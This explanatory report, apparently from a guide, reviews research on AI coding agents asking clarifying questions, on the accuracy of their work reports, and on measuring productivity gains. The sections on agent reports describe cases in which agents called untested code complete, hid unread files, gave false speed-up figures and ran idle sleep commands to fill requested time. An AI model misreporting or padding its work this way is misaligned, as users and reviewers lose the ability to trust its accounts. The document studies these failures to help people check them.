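The guide is one Anthropic employee's account of his own habits and includes no measurements. The experiments below test having the agent ask questions, but they don't compare starting work immediately with writing a plan first or with an interview in which the agent asks the user one question at a time.

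### How much the answers help

Researchers measure the value of asking by removing information from a complete task and giving the full version to a language model that plays the user. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, mostly by cutting code snippets and error messages. When the prompt required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened issues, up to 74% more than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user could also name the files to change, so part of the gain came from directions an agent could have worked out from the code.

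*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) removed chosen kinds of information, such as error messages or steps to reproduce the bug, from the same issues. One model wrote the questions and another, Seed OSS 36B, did the repair. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Its agent questioned a simulated client and then wrote the software alone.

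| Task and model asking the questions | Solved without asking | Solved after asking | Solved with everything stated | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| Bug reports, small model trained to ask | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| Upwork jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 62% |
| Upwork jobs, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 52% |

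The starting rates for the Upwork jobs are very low partly because the hidden tests expect the program to start in a certain way and accept certain inputs, and an agent that never asks may have no way to learn these details. For a small request in an existing project, the code provides much of this information, so asking should help less.

Asking closed only part of the gap, mainly because the agents stopped too soon. Li and colleagues tested nine models and found that, in typical conversations, the agents had full details of only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when they said they were ready to build. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly 3 to 6% of the time, which is a reason to have the agent restate the answers before it writes code.

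### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Those agents asked because their instructions told them to. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models either the full issue or the shortened one and made questions optional, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success lowered those rates to 18% and 3%. The same wording made Llama 3.1 70B ask about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when questions were optional, whatever the wording, but it asked roughly six per issue when required to.

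Newer agents can ask the user questions, and Claude Code, for example, has a tool for this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use such a tool well. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks by removing a fact, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess. Like the debugging benchmark described earlier, HiL-Bench measures recall and precision. Here, recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap.

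These are the results for the 150 software tasks, where a model counts as solving a task if any of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Solved with everything stated | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

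The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because a task is impossible unless the agent resolves every gap. An agent with a one-in-three chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only once in 81 attempts on average. Recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, is a better measure, and these models missed about two thirds of the gaps or more. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

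The effect of an incomplete request also depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 command-line and office tasks. They tested five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the full request and 12.5% without the goal. Without the constraints, they finished the job about as often as with the full request, but every finished run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned.

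Nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average on the full request. The estimated success rate rose to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The second figure implies that agents asked in roughly one run in 25. An agent has little reason to ask about a restriction it doesn't know about, so the user has to state restrictions such as "don't touch the customer table" without being asked. The harness also affected how often agents asked. With the same five models, they asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three, which included Codex.

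Usage data look more favourable than the benchmarks. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports Anthropic figures showing that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary by another vendor, Darwin AI, reports that 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information, and only 13% were to clarify a vague request. These figures are consistent with the benchmarks because they count only the questions Claude asked, and nobody knows how many it should have asked.

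### Questions a user can answer

Asking more questions does not reliably produce better results. In the table of answers above, the small trained model matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per issue, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the full bug report, and the rest would have wasted a real user's time.

The useful questions mostly asked for evidence that a user can see or copy. A user reporting a bug can answer "Share the stack trace" (the list of calls that led to an error), but to answer "What is the middleware execution order?" they would have to explain the program's internals. In their 2026 study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated that error messages were the most harmful information to leave out, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When they trained their model without the reward for answerable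 questions, success after asking fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% for not asking.

For the shop, "What should the report show for `[10, None, 30]`?" is a better question than "How should I handle edge cases?" The manager can answer the first in a second, and the answer can become a test.

### Asking early, but after reading the code

Getting an answer early spares an agent work that a late answer would undo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld one piece of information and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual number of steps. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks when the information came at 10%, 50% when it came at 30%, and 39% when it came at 70%, compared with 40% when it never came.

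When the goal of a code repair was unclear, agents succeeded 86% of the time with the earliest answer, 71% with the latest, and 46% with none. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that an answer in the second half of a run is worse than none, though the samples are small, with 21 combinations of task and model for the injected answers. As answers came later, the number of wasted steps, which a fully informed agent would not have taken, rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

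Li and colleagues found a larger effect on whole projects. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the Upwork jobs when it had to finish its questions before coding, but 26% when it could keep asking as it worked. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. This is surprising, since an agent free to ask at any time could have asked everything first. The researchers suggest that the agents confused assumptions they had already dropped with the client's latest answers. They ran this comparison on only two of their nine models, both among the weakest, so stronger ones may cope better.

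Agents do poorly when they ask before reading anything. On database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could also inspect the project before they asked. So the evidence favours reading first, then asking, then writing code, and asking later only about surprises.

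### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work, and *I* the cost of the interruption. Guessing costs *p* × *R* on average. Asking costs *I*, if the user can answer. So the agent should ask when

*p* × *R* > *I*

Suppose a question costs the shop's manager three minutes. With invented but plausible numbers, the choices in the weekly report look like this:

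| Choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Rework | Expected cost of guessing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Sunday, or the past seven days | 30% | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask |
| Which file the new function goes in | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | Choose, and mention it at the end |
| Whether to guard against missing figures | About 0%, because the instruction file covers it | 20 minutes | About 0 minutes | Follow the file |

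The rework should be counted in the user's time. An agent may rewrite the report in two minutes, but the manager still has to read the wrong version, work out what is wrong, explain it and read the next one. Overbuilding makes the wrong version take longer to read. If nobody would notice the mistake, *R* must also include the damage it does, so asking before deleting data is nearly always worthwhile.

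An interruption can take up more of the user's time than the reply itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If the question about dates takes 15 minutes in all, it isn't worth asking to save 12 minutes. The agent should therefore ask while the user is still at the keyboard, and put several questions in one message so that it interrupts the user only once.

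A question is worth less if the user may be unable to answer it. If the chance of a useful answer is *a*, the test becomes *a* × *p* × *R* > *I*. With *a* at 37%, the rate found for GPT-5's questions, the question about dates would still pass, because the left side is 4.4 minutes and the right side is three. If the chance of a wrong guess were 15% instead of 30%, the left side would fall to 2.2 minutes and the question would fail.

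The weak point of the rule is the agent's estimate of *p*, because an agent that doesn't notice a missing detail will treat its guess as certain. The user can compensate by naming the risky choices in the request, or by asking for a short plan when a mistake would be serious.

Agents also ask about matters that are already settled, as when they want a user to reconfirm a version number that the request called final. In HiL-Bench, nearly three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on software tasks did not concern a real gap. General encouragement to ask can add to this, as it did with Llama. A narrower instruction follows the rule more closely:

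> Read the relevant code before you ask anything. Then ask me, in one message, only about choices that the project doesn't settle and that would change what you build. Say which option you would pick for each. If there are no such choices, start work.

The default options let the user reply "yes to all", and they show the agent's guesses, as a plan does. Nobody has tested this exact wording. Some evidence suggests that training can also improve an agent's judgment about asking questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question about a real gap and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. After training, the model asked better-aimed questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Some of the improvement carried over between database work and software, in both directions.

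### Initiative that the user didn't request

If an agent should ask only when the benefit exceeds the interruption, the same test can apply to work that nobody requested. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, argue that it should. They want agents to notice problems without a prompt and then choose among four actions: notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change, or stay silent. The best action is the one with the largest value of

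expected usefulness to the developer − cost of the interruption

In their example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. At first the agent should stay silent, because the developer is busy with something else and nothing has failed. Once the developer starts editing the checkout code and warnings about the old version appear in the automated tests, the agent should notify the developer and show the evidence. If the developer has asked it to handle routine migrations, it can draft one.

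This is an argument for initiative, but not for overbuilding. A developer can simply dismiss a notification or close a separate draft, but has to find unrequested code inside a requested fix and separate it before rejecting it. Even separate drafts take time to review, and an agent that produces ten a day could easily use up more attention than it saves.

The proposal has no results of its own yet. Bui and Evangelopoulos found no deployed coding agent whose public documentation describes weighing the downside of interrupting or treating silence as a deliberate choice. However, they cite a study in which better timing raised the share of code suggestions that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%, which suggests that an agent's timing matters as well as what it offers.

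The shop's instruction file already applies this distinction by telling the agent to list other problems without fixing them. If the agent notices while building the weekly report that the import step drops refunds, it only needs to say so in one sentence in its closing message.

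## Checking what an agent says about its work and the time it saved

After a long session, few users review every command, so the agent's closing message becomes their main record of what it changed and what now works. Some messages also say how long the job took or how much time it saved. Users can check most claims about the work against the code and the session's log, but they can't use either to verify a claim about saved time.

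### "Complete", according to the agent

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents 25 large jobs that involved building, extending or tuning another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Five models attempted every job in Codex. For the building and tuning jobs, the researchers compared each final report with the logged actions, the files the agent delivered, and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if one of these contradicted it.

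| | Building a new agent | Tuning an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs that ended with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Reports that the records contradicted | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |

The records contradicted 14% of the final reports on building jobs and 16% of those on tuning jobs, nine reports in all. In all nine, the agent had said the work was complete. Agents said this in 40 reports, so the records contradicted 22.5% of them, and this rate is more relevant to a user who has just been told the work is complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted a gap. This is a reason to welcome such admissions, even though a report that claims less also contains less to contradict.

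In four of the six contradicted building reports, the agent said its code worked even though the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the right output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A single edit after the last test is enough to cause this. In another run, Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete, with all its citations in order. In the feedback one round earlier, that web-research agent had scored 5 out of 100 on both example cases, with no matching citations.

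The strict counting rule excludes from these rates any reports that were true but unhelpful. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 on the two example cases that the coding agent could see, but averaged 9.9 on six hidden cases. The coding agent could have correctly told the user that both examples passed, even though what it delivered mostly didn't work.

False or unsupported claims are also common in reports from everyday sessions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions in public repositories and found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 37.24% of them. Their standard is broader than the one in AgentSWE because it includes claims that go beyond what the log establishes, as well as false ones. One such claim is enough for a report to count, even if the report is long. Their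 published detection rates imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical users.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Runs with such a claim were more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

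Asking an agent to confirm its own work is a weak check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

### Real work and a wrong conclusion

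To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang, He and colleagues collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A claim could fall into more than one category.

| What was wrong with the claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% | The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still asked for 100 |
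| It misreported an action, a number or a check | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to six and reported a total of 14 |
| It gave an unsupported or incorrect explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, but no test had isolated that component |
| It relied on evidence about something else | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version |

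These shares cover only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Hard-to-spot errors, such as a wrong explanation for a bug that has gone away, are probably more common than the table shows.

Agents often make these claims about work they really did. One agent merged the changes for a pull request, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request was connected to the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the push didn't update it. Checking for signs that the agent had done the work would not have revealed the mistake.

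Once a user challenged a claim, resolving it took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Neither time figure includes the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

### Pull-request descriptions and the diff

Reviewers who weren't present for the session usually begin with the pull request's description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

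similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. The file part checks, for example, that test files changed if the description mentions tests. The task part checks whether the wording suits the kind of task. Only 1.7% of descriptions scored below 0.61, the cutoff for being highly inconsistent.

This figure is much lower than the 37% for session reports mainly because the score detects only crude mismatches. It can't detect, for example, that a description is wrong to claim a sorting function handles ties correctly. Even among crude mismatches, it caught only 55% of those that people had identified in a sample, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

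The team also read 432 descriptions that matched their code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% described changes that weren't in the code, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text. Omissions matter most for overbuilding, since a reviewer who relies on the description won't know to look for extra code. These omissions were the most common problem in refactoring work, at 40.5%.

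Maintainers merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Some of the inconsistent ones may have been abandoned drafts, so this gap doesn't show that reviewers reliably catch false descriptions. More than half of the inconsistent pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Inconsistency was still associated with rejection after they controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change.

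If an agent's pull request description is vague, its commit messages may be more useful. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents describe individual commits better than people do but are worse at summarising a whole pull request.

### Claims that the code is faster

Ordinary tests can't show whether a change made a program faster, because slow and fast versions can both pass them. For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to public projects, then reran some of them.

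They began with 23 fixes that the projects had rejected and whose descriptions reported a measurement. They ran the old and new code three times each on the same input. Where a description gave a number, the claim counted as reproduced if at least half of the promised improvement appeared:

measured speed-up − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speed-up − 1)

A fix that was supposed to double the speed therefore had to make the code at least 1.5 times as fast. Six of the 23 claims held up, four fixes gave a smaller gain, and 13 failed. One fix was supposed to make a function two to seven times faster, but it made the function slower at every input size. For another fix, the agent had measured the same version of the code for both its "before" and "after" figures.

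The researchers also reran 30 fixes that the projects had merged, this time with 12 runs per version at each of three input sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine showed no significant gain or ran slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the project's tests didn't cover.

The two success rates aren't comparable, because the team used different measurements and stricter rules for the merged fixes. Both samples are small and include only fixes the researchers could run. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, they also had to construct an input, which may not have resembled the case the fix was meant for. The results are still good evidence that code isn't necessarily faster because its description gives a number or because it was merged. One owner merged a Codex fix four minutes after it arrived. The fix was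 meant to store some audio data so that the program wouldn't have to recompute it, but the new code never set the value it used to recognise the stored data, so the program kept recomputing it.

People's claims about performance need checking too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people and finds that agents and people report some validation at similar rates. The supporting evidence is often incomplete, and few pull requests quantify trade-offs such as higher memory use.

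### Checks to run before accepting the work

The right check depends on what the agent claims:

| The agent's claim | Check |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Rerun the tests after the last edit, read the full output, and look at how many tests ran and how many the program skipped |
| The change is complete | Try the original request as a user would, including one case that the agent hasn't seen |
| I updated all seven places | Find all seven in the diff, then search the project for any that the agent missed |
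| The fix is on your pull request | Compare the newest commit shown on the pull request with the one the agent made |
| The new version is live and healthy | Check which version the running service reports |
| I reviewed every file | Compare the list of files with those the agent opened in the log |
| This was the cause of the bug | Undo only that part of the change and see whether the bug returns |
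| The code is twice as fast | Alternate between the old and new versions on the same realistic input, about a dozen times each, and compare the median times and the results |

The advice to read the full output comes from a case that Yang, He and colleagues describe. An agent ran a code checker but kept only the line showing how many files were checked and that no automatic fixes were made, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error, and the same line could appear even when there were errors.

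Running every check on every small edit would use up much of the time the agent saves. For the one-line fix to `total_sales`, reading the diff and running the test is enough. The slower checks are worthwhile when the user is about to merge, release or delete something based on the agent's claim.

Another model can help a user decide where to look. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the log that preceded it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. A more elaborate detector, which guided the same model with the categories of error above, found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The team scored both against its own labels and warns that the labels may share some of the detector's errors. A user can easily copy the simpler version in a fresh session, but it would probably miss about four in ten unfaithful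 claims.

Users can also ask for a report that is easier to check. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that whenever an agent claims success, it should say which version it tested, under what conditions, what evidence it has, and what it didn't verify. For the shop, the agent might write, "The test for `[10, 20, 30]` passed after my last edit. I haven't run the program on real sales data." Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions.

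### How long the agent thinks it took

Agents sometimes say how long a job will take or has taken. Timing the job can check these claims, but a language model has no internal clock. It can learn from its training text how long people take to do a task, but not how fast its current computer runs.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate their own time on 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low. On six longer tasks that required tools, estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Estimates made afterwards were worse. GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

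Those models are now old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested recent ones on 222 tasks that ranged from quiz questions to long research projects. Each agent forecast its running time and then did the task in a separate session without a time limit. The error is the larger of the forecast and actual times divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 15 minutes is off by a factor of three whether the task takes five minutes or 45.

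| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

Current agents estimate how long a task took much more accurately after finishing it, provided they can see the time. On 23 finished tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically within about 7% of the true running time when the log contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' estimates by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the error for the two GPT models came from short quiz questions. Without these questions, the three agents were typically off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.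 The agents were evidently reading the timestamps in the log, which a user can do just as well.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much work an agent did. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent issued a command to sleep after it appeared to have finished. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent's score was the same for the longest requested time as for the shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times as long.

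A preliminary test in the same study shows why a model's account of time saved should be treated with caution. Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as the model itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast about three times as long. A user who divided one forecast by the other would calculate a three- or fourfold gain using only predictions made before the work began.

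### Asking a model how long a person would have taken

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses a model to estimate counterfactual time on a large scale. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its general chat service, and had Claude answer two questions about each. One was how many hours a competent professional, with the right skills, background and tools, would need for the tasks that Claude had done. The other was how many minutes the user had spent on them with Claude. The saving is then

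saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cuts the time by about 80%, which makes the work about five times as fast.

Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. Rewording the question made little difference (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions), which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is accurate. The stronger test used 1,000 tickets (written requests for a fix or feature) from open-source software projects, where developers had estimated each task and then recorded the time it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order, and 0 means the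 two orders are unrelated.

This is a respectable result for a model that knew so little about the projects, but it supports using Claude to judge which of two tasks is longer more than using it to estimate how long either takes. The 80% figure depends on those time estimates. If Claude had doubled every estimate, the order of the tasks and the rank correlation would be the same, but the savings would look much larger. For a task put at 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, the saving is 80%. If the true time without AI were 45 minutes, the saving would be 60%.

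Claude significantly overestimated the time short tasks took and underestimated the time for long ones, and overall it tended to guess too high. Its estimates are therefore most likely to exaggerate the time saved on small requests. Showing it ten tickets with their true times didn't clearly help, since one measure of correlation improved slightly and the other got worse.

The tickets tested only Claude's estimates of how long the work takes without AI. Claude also had to guess the time with AI from the conversation, which doesn't show what the user did afterward. Anthropic names this as a main limitation, since people may spend more time checking and correcting the result, and says the estimates may overstate current gains. For code, that missing time can be a large part of the job because somebody has to read the diff.

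Overbuilding can also inflate the estimate, because Anthropic's question covers the tasks the assistant did, not the tasks the user needed. A model that answers the question as written will count the time a professional would take to write every unrequested line and test.

### METR's estimates from coding sessions

In February 2026, METR published a similar analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. For each person and day, METR divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

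METR used one model to summarise each session while keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output without AI. METR told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. These exclusions make the measure stricter than Anthropic's. Unrequested code could still count if the user accepted it, because the instructions treat moving on to a new topic without complaint as a sign of success.

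METR measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each period only once if several agents were running. This captures a person's attention better than an agent's running time would, but it misses time when a developer types nothing, such as half an hour spent reading a diff.

METR checked GPT-5's judgments against 34 estimates by its staff. Four people estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one person estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, with some larger misses, and were higher in most cases. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.46 for Claude on the software tickets. The higher correlation doesn't prove that the method is better, because GPT-5 had access to the finished work, and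 because METR was comparing estimates with other estimates. Nobody had timed how long the 34 tasks took by hand.

In another check, the number of lines one staff member committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's estimates. METR takes this as modest support for the estimates, since longer changes tend to take longer. It also means an agent that writes more code than necessary could well get a higher estimate, although METR told GPT-5 to consider a change's complexity as well as its size.

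METR calls its figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Of the eight pull requests in the validation set, 3.5 were of this kind, and they made up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI.
- People choose the tasks on which they expect an agent to help, and the sessions leave out the rest of their work.
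- Staff tend to do work they specialise in, so they would have finished sooner than the general engineer GPT-5 had to imagine.
- GPT-5 looked at each session separately and could miss work that a later session undid or repeated.

The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main sessions on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Working in parallel may really save time, but it may also encourage people to start lower-value tasks, and the data can't separate the two effects.

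METR gives an example of how a speedup on coding shrinks over a whole day. A researcher spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding with an agent, which makes the coding four times as fast. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. That figure holds only if all 16 hours of coding were worth doing. If the researcher had only four hours of coding to do by hand, the agent would cut that to one hour and the day from eight hours to five, a speedup of 1.6 times.

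### How a sixfold gain can shrink to a third

Suppose the shop's agent builds the weekly sales report and writes that the job took 20 minutes but would have taken 120 by hand, a sixfold gain. The numbers are invented, but each correction reflects a problem described above.

| Correction | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the agent's own figures | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 6 times | 100 minutes |
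| The developer would really have needed an hour | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 times | 40 minutes |
| Review and corrections took another 25 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 times | 15 minutes |

The final gain is 60 ÷ 45, or 1.33 times. Halving the estimate is within the error that METR found, and 25 minutes is a plausible time to read a new report, try it on real data and have the agent fix what is wrong. Together, the two corrections cut the agent's reported saving from 100 minutes to 15.

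Overbuilding could remove the rest of the time saved. If 15 of the 60 minutes would have gone on options and tests that the shop didn't need, the report it asked for would have taken 45 minutes by hand, and the gain would be zero. If the manager would never have paid for the report without an agent, the agent also saved no time. In that case, the shop spent 45 minutes on a report that may or may not have been worth it.

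If an estimate of 120 minutes without the agent could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure is between 40 and 360 minutes. If the work took 45 minutes with the agent, the result could be anything from a small loss to an eightfold gain. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors like these, but it doesn't remove a tendency to guess too high.

Before starting the session, a user who wants a better figure can write down how long the original request would take by hand, so that neither the agent's estimate nor the size of the diff influences the guess. The user can then time the whole job, including later repairs and any waiting when they can't do anything else. The first number is still a guess, but it covers only the work the user wanted.

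## Comparing developers' reported gains with timed work

A developer who reports that an agent saved time is usually guessing how long the work would have taken without it, and an overbuilt change can inflate that guess. The reported time with the agent can also be wrong if the developer relies on memory. Work with an agent is split between writing the request, waiting, reading the diff, correcting it, and waiting again, and people easily forget the parts in which they weren't writing code. A job that took less effort may also feel as if it took less time. To measure these errors, researchers have to time work with and without AI, then ask the same people how they think AI affected the time they spent.

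### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are far behind current ones, so the trial's result is out of date, but its design is still the best example of how to compare developers' reported gains with timed work.

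Each developer listed the tasks they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. They did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and reported how long all of this had taken. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens. The measure was

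change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI made the work faster.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The 19% figure is adjusted for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The unadjusted averages differ by 34%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

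Forgetting time spent waiting for the model and dealing with its output explains only part of this error. Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the model and about 9% reviewing or cleaning up its output, which comes to about 15 minutes here. A developer who forgot all 15 would remember 104 minutes and should still see no saving. To believe in a 20% saving, they must also have thought the task would take about 130 minutes by hand.

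The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time either kind took. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

The trial also shows how overbuilding can hide a slowdown. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work. A company counting lines would have recorded a large productivity gain even though the work took longer. The trial avoided this mistake because the developers had fixed the tasks before the coin flip, so extra code for the same task didn't count as more output. It is unclear whether the extra code helped cause the slowdown, since developers who said AI had widened the scope of their tasks were slowed less than the others.

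### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
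| The original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
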